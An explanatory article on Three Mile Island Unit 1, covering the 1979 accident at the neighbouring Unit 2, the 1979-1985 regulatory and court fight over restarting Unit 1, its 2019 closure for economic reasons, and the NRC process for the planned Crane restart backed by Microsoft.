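# Three Mile Island Unit 1 after 1979: the 1985 restart, the 2019 closure and the Microsoft agreement

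## The two reactors, the license and how a power plant earns money

Three Mile Island Unit 1 is a nuclear reactor on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles southeast of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. It entered commercial service in September 1974. Unit 2, the reactor next to it, partly melted down on March 28, 1979, and never ran again. Unit 1 was undamaged but stayed shut until October 1985 while regulators, courts and residents disputed whether its owner was fit to run it. It then ran until September 2019, when it closed because it was losing money. Since 2024 its present owner, Constellation Energy, has been preparing to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center, and Microsoft has agreed to buy its output for 20 years.

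Understanding the disputes over Unit 1 requires some knowledge of how the reactor works, what its license permits and how its owner earns money.

### How Unit 1 makes electricity

Babcock & Wilcox, an American engineering company, supplied both reactors on the island. Both are pressurized water reactors. In Unit 1, uranium fuel inside a thick steel vessel gives off heat as its atoms split. Pumps push water past the fuel under enough pressure that the water gets very hot without boiling. The hot water flows through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate supply of water outside them. This second supply boils, and the steam spins a turbine that drives an electrical generator. A condenser turns the used steam back into water for reuse, and two large cooling towers release the leftover heat. Because the two water supplies never mix, the turbine side of the plant stays almost free of radioactive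 contamination.

The reactor can produce 2,568 megawatts of heat, of which a little under a third, about 835 megawatts, leaves the plant as electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures how fast a plant produces energy. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour. Running at 835 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would produce about 7.31 million MWh. Unit 1 can't run all year every year, because crews have to stop it every second year to refuel it. At 95 percent of full power, the yearly total is about 6.95 million MWh. Unit 1 delivered 6.86 million MWh in 2017, when it stopped in the autumn, and 7.34 million in 2018, when it ran all year.

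Published figures for the net capacity of Unit 1 (the power left after the plant has met its own needs) range from 819 to 837 MW. Seasonal changes in output probably explain most of the spread, since steam plants lose some efficiency when their cooling water is warm. The plant averaged 852 MW in January 2018 and 819 MW that August, so 819 looks like a summer figure, while 837 matches the average for the whole year. The most useful figure is 835 MW, the output Constellation promises from the restarted plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

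### The accident at Unit 2

Unit 2 was slightly larger than Unit 1 and had been in commercial service for only three months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the accident there. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stopped, which left the reactor without its normal way of losing heat. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, and they took a high reading in a neighboring tank, the pressurizer, as a sign that water still covered the fuel, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the coolant pumps, which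 had begun to vibrate. The water level fell, the core overheated and part of it melted. The roughly two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem above the natural background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The commission found no detectable health effects, and reviews by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh judged the effects on physical health negligible.

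Unit 1 was off that morning because its crews had shut it down on February 17 for routine refueling, in which they replace part of the fuel. It had its own reactor vessel and cooling system, so the loss of water in Unit 2 could not harm its core. But it shared a manufacturer, a basic design and an owner with the wrecked reactor, and all of these became grounds for keeping it shut.

### Who has owned it

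In 1979 General Public Utilities (GPU), a holding company, owned the plant, and its subsidiary Metropolitan Edison operated both reactors. GPU returned Unit 1 to service in 1985 and kept it for more than a decade. In July 1998 AmerGen, a joint venture of PECO Energy of Philadelphia and the British nuclear operator British Energy, agreed to buy the reactor, which had cost about $400 million to build, for $100 million.

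PECO merged with the Chicago company Unicom in 2000 to form Exelon, which inherited half of AmerGen and bought the British half in 2003. Exelon's generating arm ran Unit 1 until closing it in 2019. Exelon spun off that arm as Constellation in 2022, so the company now trying to reopen Unit 1 is the same business that closed it, though its name and shareholders have changed.

Unit 2 stayed with GPU, which merged into the Ohio utility FirstEnergy in 2001. TMI-2 Solutions, a subsidiary of the cleanup company EnergySolutions, has held the Unit 2 license since December 2020. Constellation's restart does not involve Unit 2, which has had 99 percent of its fuel removed and has no prospect of running again.

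### What an operating license permits

A power reactor in the United States needs an operating license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal body that also writes the safety rules and inspects the plants. Since the accident, the NRC has kept at least two inspectors living near each plant and working only there. Unit 1's license dates from April 19, 1974, some months before the NRC took over as regulator from the Atomic Energy Commission. A renewal in October 2009 added 20 years to the initial 40-year term, moving the expiry date to April 19, 2034, according to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*. Constellation plans to apply for a second renewal in early 2029 and hopes to run the plant until 2054.

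Among other conditions, a license caps the heat that the reactor may produce and requires the owner to test equipment against set technical limits, train operators on a replica of the control room, and maintain security and emergency plans. Emergency planning covers two zones around the plant. One extends 10 miles, mainly because people could breathe in radioactive material, and the other about 50 miles, because food and water could be contaminated. In 2010 about 211,000 people lived in the smaller zone around Three Mile Island. The rules, plans and limits that a plant must meet under its license make up its licensing basis.

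The NRC is responsible for safety, security and environmental protection at nuclear plants. It does not regulate their profitability, and it cannot make an owner keep an unprofitable plant open.

An owner closing a reactor must certify to the NRC that it has permanently stopped operating the reactor and has removed the fuel from the reactor vessel. Dennis Moore, who leads the licensing work for the restart at Constellation, explains in *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis* that once the NRC has put both certifications on file, the license no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel in it. The license continues under a reduced licensing basis until decommissioning, the process of taking a closed reactor out of service, is complete. The NRC expected this to happen in 2079 for Unit 1.

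Because of this change, Constellation had to ask for a license amendment in June 2025 just to receive new fuel at the site. Combs (2026) reported in *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* that the NRC has since agreed, and that the company may store fuel there while the review of the restart continues. Loading it into the reactor still requires the approval that would undo the closure.

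The two certifications also clear up a small conflict over when Unit 1 closed. The reactor shut down on September 20, 2019, and its fuel was out by September 26. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the site lists both dates, but elsewhere on the same page gives September 26 as the end of operations. September 20 is the better date for the closure because the plant made no electricity after it, though September 26 matters for the license.

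### The two incomes of a plant in PJM

Unit 1 sold its output through PJM, which operates the grid and the wholesale electricity markets in Pennsylvania, Washington, DC, and all or part of a dozen other states. A power plant there has two main sources of income.

A plant earns part of its income by selling electricity. Plant owners offer power at a price for each hour of the following day, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet expected demand. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every plant, apart from local differences where the power lines are full. A second market, on the day itself, handles any differences from the day-ahead plan. A nuclear plant saves very little money by running below full power, so its owner offers at a low price and takes whatever the market pays. In many hours the plant that sets the price burns natural gas, so cheap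 gas reduces a nuclear plant's income even though its own costs have not changed.

At an illustrative price of $40 per MWh, a year's output of 6.95 million MWh would bring in $278 million. At $30, it would bring in about $209 million, but the plant's costs would barely change. Moore puts the annual payroll before the closure at about $60 million, for more than 600 full-time workers, and the owner has to pay that whatever the price of electricity.

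The other income comes from the capacity market, an auction in which PJM pays owners for promising that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM estimates the highest demand on the grid that year and adds a reserve. Owners then name the price at which they will commit their plants, and PJM again accepts the lowest offers first until it has enough. The owners it selects receive the same price per megawatt, apart from regional differences, and face penalties if their plants fail to deliver when the grid is short of power. An owner that asks for more than the final price gets no capacity payment for that year, though its plant can still sell electricity. Prices are in dollars per megawatt per day. At $100, an owner with 800 MW committed would earn $29.2 million over the year, and at $300 it would earn $87.6 million. That is less than the income from electricity, but it can determine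 whether a plant covers its costs.

To sell capacity, a plant also needs capacity interconnection rights, which entitle it to have a stated number of megawatts counted as deliverable to the grid at peak demand. Constellation faced possible delays in connecting Crane to the grid and proposed to move rights from Eddystone, another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, approved the transfer of 760 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

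An owner can reduce this uncertainty with a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to sell a plant's output on agreed terms. Unit 1 did not have a large enough contract of this kind in 2019. The Microsoft contract is a power purchase agreement.

### Unit 1 from 1974 to late 2026

The dates of the licensing steps below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Moore, except those for 2026, which come from World Nuclear News and Combs. World Nuclear News is the source for September 2026.

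| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 19, 1974 | Unit 1 receives its operating license |
| September 2, 1974 | Commercial service begins |
| February 17, 1979 | Unit 1 shuts down for refueling |
| March 28, 1979 | Unit 2 partly melts down |
| October 9, 1985 | Unit 1 returns to service after the dispute over its owner |
| July 1998 | AmerGen agrees to buy Unit 1 |
| 2003 | Exelon becomes sole owner |
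| October 22, 2009 | The NRC renews the license to 2034 |
| January 24, 2010 | Unit 1 returns to service with new steam generators |
| June 20, 2017 | Exelon notifies the NRC that it intends to close the reactor |
| September 20, 2019 | Unit 1 shuts down |
| September 26, 2019 | The reactor vessel is empty of fuel |
| 2022 | Constellation separates from Exelon |
| September 20, 2024 | Constellation announces the restart |
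| November 2024 | Constellation asks the NRC for the exemption it needs to reverse the closure |
| May 13, 2025 | The NRC approves the name Crane Clean Energy Center |
| 2025 | The Department of Energy closes a $1 billion loan for the restart |
| By June 8, 2026 | FERC approves the transfer of capacity rights; the NRC publishes draft environmental findings |
| By July 13, 2026 | The NRC allows new fuel on the site |
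| September 2026 | The NRC concludes that the restart would have no significant environmental impact |

The environmental finding did not authorize a restart. In late September 2026, World Nuclear News described the exemption and three license amendments that Constellation needs as requests submitted for the NRC's approval. Constellation said then that the work was ahead of schedule and that the plant would return in 2027. NRC officials told a public meeting in July that the plant was on track to produce power by the middle of 2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026), but Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, gave the second half of the year in American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Either date allows time for the emergency exercise that Moore lists for February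 2027, which the plant must complete before the NRC can give final approval to its emergency plan.

According to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), no commercial reactor anywhere is known to have generated electricity again after entering decommissioning, so there is no precedent for judging these dates. Crane is one of three American plants attempting such a return to service, along with Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa.

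## Whether the owner was fit to run Unit 1: the dispute of 1979 to 1985

On July 2, 1979, three months after the accident at Unit 2, the NRC ordered Metropolitan Edison to keep Unit 1 shut. The five commissioners who head the agency wrote that they lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company could run the reactor without endangering the public. They did not quantify this standard, so its meaning depended on what they chose to examine. By their own account, they then examined the company's management more extensively than any other in the agency's history.

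### How honesty became part of the safety test

On August 9, 1979, the NRC ordered a hearing before a Licensing Board of one lawyer and two scientists. The board had to decide whether a list of changes proposed by the NRC staff was "necessary and sufficient" for safe operation. Some of these changes required the company to retrain and re-examine its operators, and to show that it had the managers and resources to run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2. In March 1980 the commissioners added 13 specific questions about management, including how the company's record of violations compared with the rest of the industry's.

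The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), known as CLI-85-09, contains the fullest definition of fitness. The commissioners issued it on May 29, 1985, to allow the restart. They divided fitness into competence and integrity. Competence meant having the technical resources and skills to run the plant safely. Integrity, which they found harder to define, meant having enough character to run it safely and obey the rules. Evidence of integrity could include a company's candor, its willingness to follow regulations and its acceptance of responsibility. The commissioners said they should judge the whole pattern of conduct, including any corrections, and not single acts in isolation.

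James Asselstine, the only commissioner to vote against the restart, explained that a safety regulator needs to care about an owner's character because NRC inspectors can check only a small part of what happens at a plant. For the rest, the agency depends on the owner to follow the rules when no inspector is present and to report accurately.

### Two reviews at once

An owner can normally contest an NRC enforcement order at a hearing before the order takes effect. In 1979 the commissioners made the shutdown effective immediately, so Metropolitan Edison lost the use of its license before it got a hearing. Because of this, the commissioners provided for two reviews of the Licensing Board's findings.

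The ordinary appeal went to an Appeal Board and then to the commissioners. In a separate "effectiveness review," the commissioners alone decided whether the concerns behind the immediate shutdown still justified it. If the concerns no longer did, Unit 1 could run while the appeals continued. This allowed the commissioners to approve the restart in May 1985 with two issues still unsettled.

The hearings were expected to last 60 days and lead to a decision within a year. Instead, the board sat for more than 155 days and thirteen parties took part. By August 1985 the record had passed 100,000 pages, according to *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), in which the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, reviewed the restart. The legal proceedings caused only part of the delay. In 1981 thiosulfate, a corrosive chemical, got into the reactor's cooling water and damaged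 the steam generators, and the owner finished the repairs only shortly before the 1985 vote.

### The evidence against the owner

The most serious charge was that operators at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests. They had to measure water leakage from the reactor's cooling system every 72 hours and begin shutting the reactor down if it exceeded one gallon a minute. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, told the NRC in May 1979 that he and his colleagues had repeated the test until they got a passing result, thrown away failed results, and secretly added water or hydrogen to distort the measurement. NRC staff found that the leakage had exceeded the limit from March 22, 1979, until the accident on March 28. Judge Adams, who dissented from the Third Circuit's ruling, concluded that the falsification had contributed directly to the accident, because an honest test would have required a shutdown.

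The NRC began investigating Hartman's account only after he repeated it on television in March 1980, and it stopped a month later when the Justice Department took up the case. A grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison on 11 counts. In February 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one, failing to maintain an adequate leak test, and no contest to six more. The court convicted it on those seven and dismissed the other four. The prosecutor told the court that supervisors had known of the practice, and that the company had changed nothing after an NRC inspector discovered it in October 1978.

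The evidence of falsified leak tests was weaker at Unit 1. NRC staff reviewed 645 tests from the year before the accident and found that operators had done 38 improperly. Only three of the 38 would have shown too much leakage if done correctly, so the commissioners saw no motive for falsification and no pattern of it.

In 1981, NRC staff investigated two senior reactor operators for cheating on the agency's license examinations. The Licensing Board had been about to publish a favorable decision on management, but in October it reopened the hearing and appointed a Special Master to question the operators. Managers had also certified one employee for the NRC's examination although they knew he had cheated on the company's own. In July 1982 the board again decided in favor of restart, but it required outside audits of the training program, surprise inspections of classes and checks of examination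 answers for signs of copying.

In May 1984 the Appeal Board held that the cheating might be a sign of wider failures in training, and that the outside experts who had praised the program should say whether they still thought well of it. They said they did, and after another hearing the Licensing Board found on May 3, 1985, that the training was adequate, provided that the company began evaluating its operators on the job.

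The Appeal Board had also asked for a hearing on a mailgram, a kind of telegram delivered by post, that Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company GPU, sent to Congressman Morris Udall on May 9, 1979. On the first day of the accident, burning hydrogen had made the pressure in the building around the Unit 2 reactor jump from about 3 to 28 pounds per square inch, a sign of core damage. On May 7, a supervisor told visitors, including Udall, that company staff and an NRC inspector had seen the jump. Dieckamp wrote in the mailgram that there was no evidence that anyone had interpreted it as core damage at the time or had withheld information. If he knew otherwise, he had misled Congress. The Licensing Board had not yet ruled on this when the commissioners voted. On August 19, 1985, it found that he had a reasonable basis for believing what he wrote.

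In July 1984 the NRC's staff wrote that if they had known earlier about Metropolitan Edison's pattern of conduct, they would probably have concluded that the company failed the reasonable assurance test. They still recommended restart, because a different company, GPU Nuclear, now held the license and had a better record.

### The majority's case for restart

The majority in CLI-85-09 based its argument on that distinction. It started from the legal rule that an immediate shutdown is an emergency measure, which the NRC must lift once it has adequately resolved the concerns that led to it. On this reading, the commissioners could not keep Unit 1 shut to punish anyone, and only the management that would run the reactor in 1985 mattered.

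They then argued that this management was new. GPU Nuclear, which GPU had created to run its reactors, had replaced Metropolitan Edison in January 1982. Eight of its twelve senior officers had joined the GPU group after the accident, and three of the other four had never been involved with Metropolitan Edison. Of 435 key employees, 235 had arrived since the accident and another 100 had come from other parts of the group. The workforce assigned to Unit 1 had grown from about 315 to 915, and the training staff from 7 to 55. Three outside directors now oversaw safety.

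The majority's argument also required that nobody in charge had taken part in the misconduct. For this the majority relied partly on a condition the commissioners had imposed in February 1985, which barred anyone who had operated Unit 2 before the accident, and several of that plant's managers, from responsible posts at Unit 1 without the commissioners' approval. The commissioners exempted Michael Ross, Unit 1's manager of operations, after NRC investigators cleared him. For top executives, the majority relied on the federal prosecutor's statement to the court that his evidence did not indicate that any director or officer of GPU Nuclear had known of the falsified tests.

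The cheating was harder to blame on a company that no longer ran the plant. The majority conceded that managers had been slow to admit the cheating and discipline those responsible, but it found no proof that the current leaders had encouraged it. It also noted that these leaders had since interviewed operators personally and rebuilt the training program.

That left two unsettled issues, training and possible wrongdoing by Dieckamp. Three hearings had examined training, and the board had approved it. Dieckamp was still president of GPU and sat on GPU Nuclear's board, but he did not run the reactor from day to day. The commissioners wrote that even a finding of wrongdoing against him would not lead them to shut the plant.

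The NRC therefore lifted the orders. It required GPU Nuclear to raise the reactor's power in stages, under closer supervision than usual, but only because Unit 1 had been idle for six years. It declined to adopt an earlier staff proposal to hold the reactor at 25 percent power, with inspectors present around the clock, as a safeguard against dishonesty.

### What the opponents disputed

Asselstine denied that personnel changes had cured the problem. He thought the other commissioners had considered each offense separately, noting that someone involved had since moved to another job, and had never asked why the same company kept offending. GPU could bring most of those people back after the restart. His best evidence came from after the reorganization. Richard Parks, an engineer on the Unit 2 cleanup, had complained about safety violations and said he lost his job for it. The Labor Department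 upheld his discrimination complaint, and NRC staff concluded that the violations were at least partly deliberate. NRC staff had also told the commissioners that GPU Nuclear was the most difficult owner they had dealt with when it came to proving that electrical equipment would survive an accident. Asselstine thought the company had improved its training in response to the threat of further delay.

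Nunzio Palladino, the NRC's chairman, replied that the commissioners had handled the offenses one at a time because that was how they had come to light, and that the management changes were substantial. Frederick Bernthal voted for restart, although he had wanted more hearings for the sake of public confidence. He noted that nobody had seriously tried to close Oyster Creek, another reactor run by the same managers. This was a fair charge of inconsistency, but it did not show which of the two plants the NRC had misjudged.

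Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group in Harrisburg, challenged the evidence that the present leaders were innocent. The parties had never been able to cross-examine anyone about the leak tests at a public hearing. NRC staff had discouraged them from raising the matter while the criminal case was open, and the Licensing Board had made its favorable 1981 finding expressly subject to the outcome of that case. The Appeal Board ordered a hearing in 1983, but the commissioners overruled it by 3 votes to 2 in February 1985 and promised a separate inquiry into the individuals involved. The month before, the Philadelphia Inquirer had reported that the Justice Department was looking into whether the NRC itself had lied about a Three Mile Island investigation, in an article reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Alert Island Update 1985* (1985).

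The weakest part of the majority's case was its reliance on removing the people responsible, which is a remedy only if someone knows who they were. The ban on former Unit 2 operators partly avoided this problem because it applied to them whether or not they were guilty. But for the most senior executives, the commissioners had little to go on beyond the prosecutor's statement, which was made at a plea hearing and rested on secret grand jury evidence.

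The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, argued that the many new conditions on Unit 1 amounted to an amendment of the license, which would give the public a right to a hearing. It also argued that the commissioners could not approve a restart until the boards had decided every issue in the company's favor. It had also disputed before the Licensing Board that the training program was adequate.

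Pennsylvania opposed restarting Unit 1 until GPU had secured the money to clean up Unit 2, and questioned whether Unit 1 could run safely beside it. The majority answered that the two units were almost completely separate and that the electricity industry had committed $25 million a year for six years. Governor Dick Thornburgh and both of the state's senators had also asked for more hearings on the company's competence before any restart, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win*.

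### Whether residents' fear counts as environmental harm

Residents could dread the restart even if they accepted everything the NRC said about GPU Nuclear, and People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of residents, argued that this dread was itself a harm the NRC had to consider. It relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. PANE said that the accident had left people with anxiety and with physical complaints such as rashes and ulcers, and that running Unit 1 would keep them from recovering and damage their communities. In December 1980 the commissioners split 2 to 2 on whether to hear this argument, which kept it out of the hearing, and in September 1981 they voted 3 to 2 against it.

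PANE won in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that NEPA protects human health, including psychological health. When the NRC objected that distress was hard to measure, Wright replied that the act tells agencies to develop ways of weighing values they can't yet quantify. Earlier courts had refused to count neighbors' worries about jails and public housing, but he thought a medical condition following a nuclear accident was different from a general dislike of a project.

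The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling on April 19, 1983. Justice William Rehnquist's opinion in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* accepted that health can include psychological health. The dispute was about causation. Rehnquist read "environment" to mean the physical environment, and held that an effect counts only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a physical change. He compared this to proximate cause, the rule that a person is liable only for injuries closely enough connected to their actions.

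Running Unit 1 would have direct physical effects, such as low-level radiation, fog from the cooling towers and warm water in the river, and the NRC had studied them. PANE alleged a less direct harm, in which the restart would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. Because a risk has not yet happened in the physical world, Rehnquist considered the illness too far removed from any physical effect for NEPA to cover it. Otherwise, he argued, an agency might have to study the anxiety of residents' relatives in other states. It would also have to separate people made ill by fear from people made ill by disagreement with a policy, who should pursue their objections through politics. Neither the severity of the harm nor the 1979 accident changed this, because NEPA concerns the future effects of future actions.

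The ruling did not exclude every claim based on fear. The justices called harm from an actual accident "an entirely different case," and did not decide whether allowing the restart was a major federal action. Justice William Brennan added that psychological injury could qualify if it came from the direct sensory impact of a physical change. *Psychological harm after PANE*, a law article on the decision, went further, arguing that the Court's reasoning generally requires agencies to consider psychological effects.

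Rehnquist's suggestion that residents turn to politics was not much help, because they had already tried it. Dauphin, Cumberland and Lebanon counties voted on the restart in an advisory ballot on May 18, 1982, and a majority in each county opposed it. Three Mile Island Alert's *Shocking Disregard* describes the rejection as overwhelming. The commissioners called such votes a valuable indication of public concern, but wrote that a vote could not bind them because Congress had told them to decide by their own expert judgment of safety.

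### The courts, the restart and the years after

Three Mile Island Alert went to the Third Circuit within minutes of the vote on May 29. Time reported that police arrested more than 80 demonstrators. On June 7 the court issued a stay, which kept Unit 1 shut while the judges considered the case.

The Third Circuit ruled for the NRC on August 27, by 2 votes to 1. The majority considered only whether the commissioners had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether the judges themselves would have trusted GPU Nuclear. It held that lifting a suspension restored a right the owner already had, so the restart order did not amend the license or trigger the hearing right that comes with an amendment. The commissioners had said that CLI-85-09 rested entirely on the formal record, but the court found that its facts about new personnel came from outside it. Nobody disputed those facts, however, and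 the opponents had already had the chance to question Ross and Dieckamp.

Adams thought the commissioners had "transformed a postponement into a cancellation" by never holding the hearing on leak tests. He noted that the NRC had admitted in its own brief that it amended the license, and that the owner now had to meet 155 new conditions. He wanted only a limited hearing on the leak tests and on a false statement the company had made to the NRC about the accident, not a permanent shutdown of Unit 1. On the narrow question of whether the public had received the hearing it was promised, his argument was stronger than the commission's.

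The full court voted 10 to 2 against rehearing the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd*, but left the stay in place for a few more days so that the opponents could appeal. On October 2 the Supreme Court declined to extend the stay. Its order in *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985) records only Justice Brennan as willing to extend it. Unit 1 began generating electricity at 4:02 a.m. on October 9, according to Stars and Stripes' *TMI's unit 1 reactor finally back on line* (1985).

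Unit 1 had problems in its first months after the restart. In October two technicians tested a relief valve incorrectly, and an NRC inspector later found the printed results in a wastebasket, according to a news report reprinted in Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Alert Island Update 1986* (1986). The discovery was awkward because the plant's former operator had a conviction over leak tests. The NRC official in charge of the restart saw no immediate danger but was concerned about the technicians' conduct. Around the start of December a generator fault shut the reactor down and released a minute amount of radioactivity. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that GPU Nuclear restarted the reactor about 12 hours later and planned to bring it back to 75 percent power.

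Unit 1 then ran until 2019 without an accident like the one at Unit 2. Asselstine had doubted the repaired steam generators, but they lasted until the owner replaced them in an outage that ended in January 2010. In 2018, its last full year, the plant ran at close to full power all year. This record supports the majority's prediction that Unit 1 could run safely. It is weaker evidence about GPU's character, since GPU agreed to sell the reactor in 1998 and other companies ran it for most of the time that followed.

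## What permanent closure meant: the 2019 shutdown and the way back

When Exelon closed Unit 1 in September 2019, it certified to the NRC that the closure was permanent. The plant was losing money, and the certification ended Exelon's authority to operate it, but the major equipment stayed in place and could be restored. Constellation's plan to reopen the plant depends on that equipment.

### Why Unit 1 lost money

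From the late 2000s, drilling companies extracted large amounts of natural gas from shale, much of it in Pennsylvania. Gas became cheap, which lowered electricity prices in PJM and reduced the income of nuclear plants.

Unit 1 could not easily absorb the loss because the 1979 accident had left it as the only usable reactor on its site. A nuclear plant needs guards, a training department and an emergency plan whether it has one reactor or two. The other four nuclear plants in Pennsylvania had two reactors each and could spread these costs over far more electricity.

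At a plant this size, a small gap between cost and price can cause a large annual loss. If the reactor produces 7.08 million MWh in a year at a cost of $44 per MWh and the electricity sells for $39, the owner loses $5 per MWh, or about $35 million over the year. These prices are illustrative, not taken from Exelon's accounts, and they leave out capacity income. With 800 MW committed, a capacity price of about $121 per megawatt per day would cover the loss.

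In May 2017 Exelon failed for the third year in a row to sell Unit 1's capacity in PJM's main auction. On May 30 it announced that it would close the reactor in 2019 unless Pennsylvania changed its energy policy.

### The subsidy Pennsylvania did not pass

Illinois and New York had decided in 2016 to pay some nuclear plants for producing electricity without carbon emissions, and Exelon wanted similar support in Pennsylvania. In the spring of 2019, state lawmakers considered bills that would have required electricity suppliers to buy credits from nuclear plants. The bills would have cost customers an estimated $500 million a year.

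Supporters argued that the market paid nuclear plants nothing for avoiding carbon emissions, and that fossil fuel plants would replace much of the lost electricity if a nuclear plant closed. They also wanted to save the jobs at Three Mile Island. Opponents, including gas producers and large industrial customers, objected that the public would be paying the owners of reactors that were still profitable.

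The value of the subsidy depended on how many reactors would have closed without it. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, so replacing Unit 1 with gas would add about 2.8 million tons a year. If the subsidy saved only Unit 1, customers would pay about $177 for each ton avoided. If it saved all nine of the state's reactors, which produced about 83 million MWh a year, they would pay about $15 per ton. Paying only Unit 1, and just enough to cover the illustrative loss of $5 per MWh, would have cost about $12.50 per ton.

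The legislature passed neither bill, and on May 8, 2019, Exelon confirmed that it would close Unit 1. Later events supported the opponents' view of the other eight reactors, which all stayed open. The owner of Beaver Valley, near Pittsburgh, had also announced that it would close its plant but reversed the decision in 2020, citing the governor's planned carbon price.

### How the NRC can reverse a permanent closure

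Under 10 CFR 50.82, running Unit 1 was prohibited once the NRC had both of Exelon's certifications on file. Exelon certified its decision to close the unit in a letter dated June 20, 2017, and the removal of the fuel in a letter dated September 26, 2019 (Ballard, 2026, *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center Issuance of Amendment No. 307*).

The 2017 letter did not commit Exelon to closing. For example, Entergy, then the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, certified in January 2017 that it would close that reactor by October 2018, but later changed the date and ran it until May 2022. NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) describes this history. Unit 1's legal status changed with the second letter, after workers had removed the fuel from the reactor.

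The owner then reduced the plant's licensing basis in stages. Workers moved the used fuel into dry casks, sealed containers that need no cooling water. In April 2022 the NRC removed from the plant's license the remaining authority to store fuel. The emergency and security plans shrank to cover only the casks, according to Moore, and the owner no longer had to maintain a control room simulator or most of its engineering programs.

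NRC regulations specify no mechanism for reopening a retired reactor, as the agency acknowledged in 2021 when it turned down a petition to write criteria for doing so. But it also wrote that "there is no statute or regulation prohibiting such action." In a 2016 letter to the Nuclear Energy Information Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, the agency had written that an owner would have to apply for authority to operate and show that it met all the relevant requirements.

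Palisades was the first plant to test this position. Its current owner, Holtec, asked the NRC for a one-time exemption from the ban on operating so that it could withdraw the two certifications. The NRC can grant an exemption if it is lawful, poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and is consistent with national security. Special circumstances must also exist, such as when applying the rule would not serve its purpose.

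The NRC reasoned that the certifications are meant to inform the agency and the public of an owner's plans, and to set a date from which inspections, fees and safety programs can change. It found nothing in the rule's history suggesting that the ban was meant to be irreversible. It also noted that a reopened plant would still have to be decommissioned after it closed again. It granted the exemption on July 24, 2025.

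On this reading, "permanent" has a weak meaning, closer to a declared plan than a binding commitment, and the argument from the rule's history relies partly on what that history does not mention. But the exemption did not by itself allow Holtec to run the reactor. For safety, the NRC relied on separate approvals it issued the same day, which restored the plant's operating rules and emergency plan.

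Constellation is following the same route. It requested its exemption on November 19, 2024. In July 2025 it asked for a license amendment to restore the technical limits and other conditions for running the reactor, and in October for two more to restore the full emergency and security plans. In February 2026 the NRC (2026) gave the public until April 27 to request a formal hearing. In 1985, by contrast, opponents had no right to a new hearing, because the Third Circuit held that the restart order did not amend the license.

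Several steps remain before Constellation can load fuel. NRC inspectors must examine the plant and its security. In February 2027 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) will lead a graded emergency exercise with the company, the state and the five counties within ten miles of the plant, according to The Express. Constellation must also send the NRC a letter listing the restoration work still to be done. If the NRC then approves the exemption and the amendments, Constellation can withdraw the two certifications, which it must do before putting fuel in the reactor.

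New fuel can arrive earlier under a separate amendment the NRC issued on July 1, 2026. Constellation must first restore the equipment and procedures for storing it, according to Ballard. Before putting any fuel in a storage pool, the company must fill the pool with water containing boron, which helps prevent a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. It must check the boron and the water level every seven days. In the dry storage vault, it must leave 12 positions empty, also to help prevent a chain reaction.

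In June 2026 the NRC (2026) said it expected to make its final decision on the restart in 2027. Constellation has moved its target for restarting the plant from 2028 to 2027, though Inside Climate News' *Foes and Friends of Nuclear Power Face Off Near Three Mile Island* (2025) still gives 2028. The new target leaves at most ten months after the emergency exercise for approval, fuel loading and testing, and only about four if the plant is to produce power by mid-2027.

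### What Constellation has to repair

Most of the plant's major systems had been idle, drained and without power since the closure, but nobody had removed any major component. Constellation inspected the main generator and prepared it for long-term storage. It also inspected the main transformers, which raise the voltage of the plant's electricity for the grid, and concluded that they needed replacing.

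The steam generators, which date from 2009, mattered most to the decision because replacing them again would have been a major project. Constellation inspected their tubes in the spring of 2024, before it announced the restart, while Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff observed part of the work. Moore reports no abnormal conditions. The NRC gives more detail, reporting some degradation but not enough to have threatened the tubes' strength or caused excessive leakage during the last period of operation. This is good evidence that the tubes were sound in 2019, though Constellation still has to show that they will remain sound in service.

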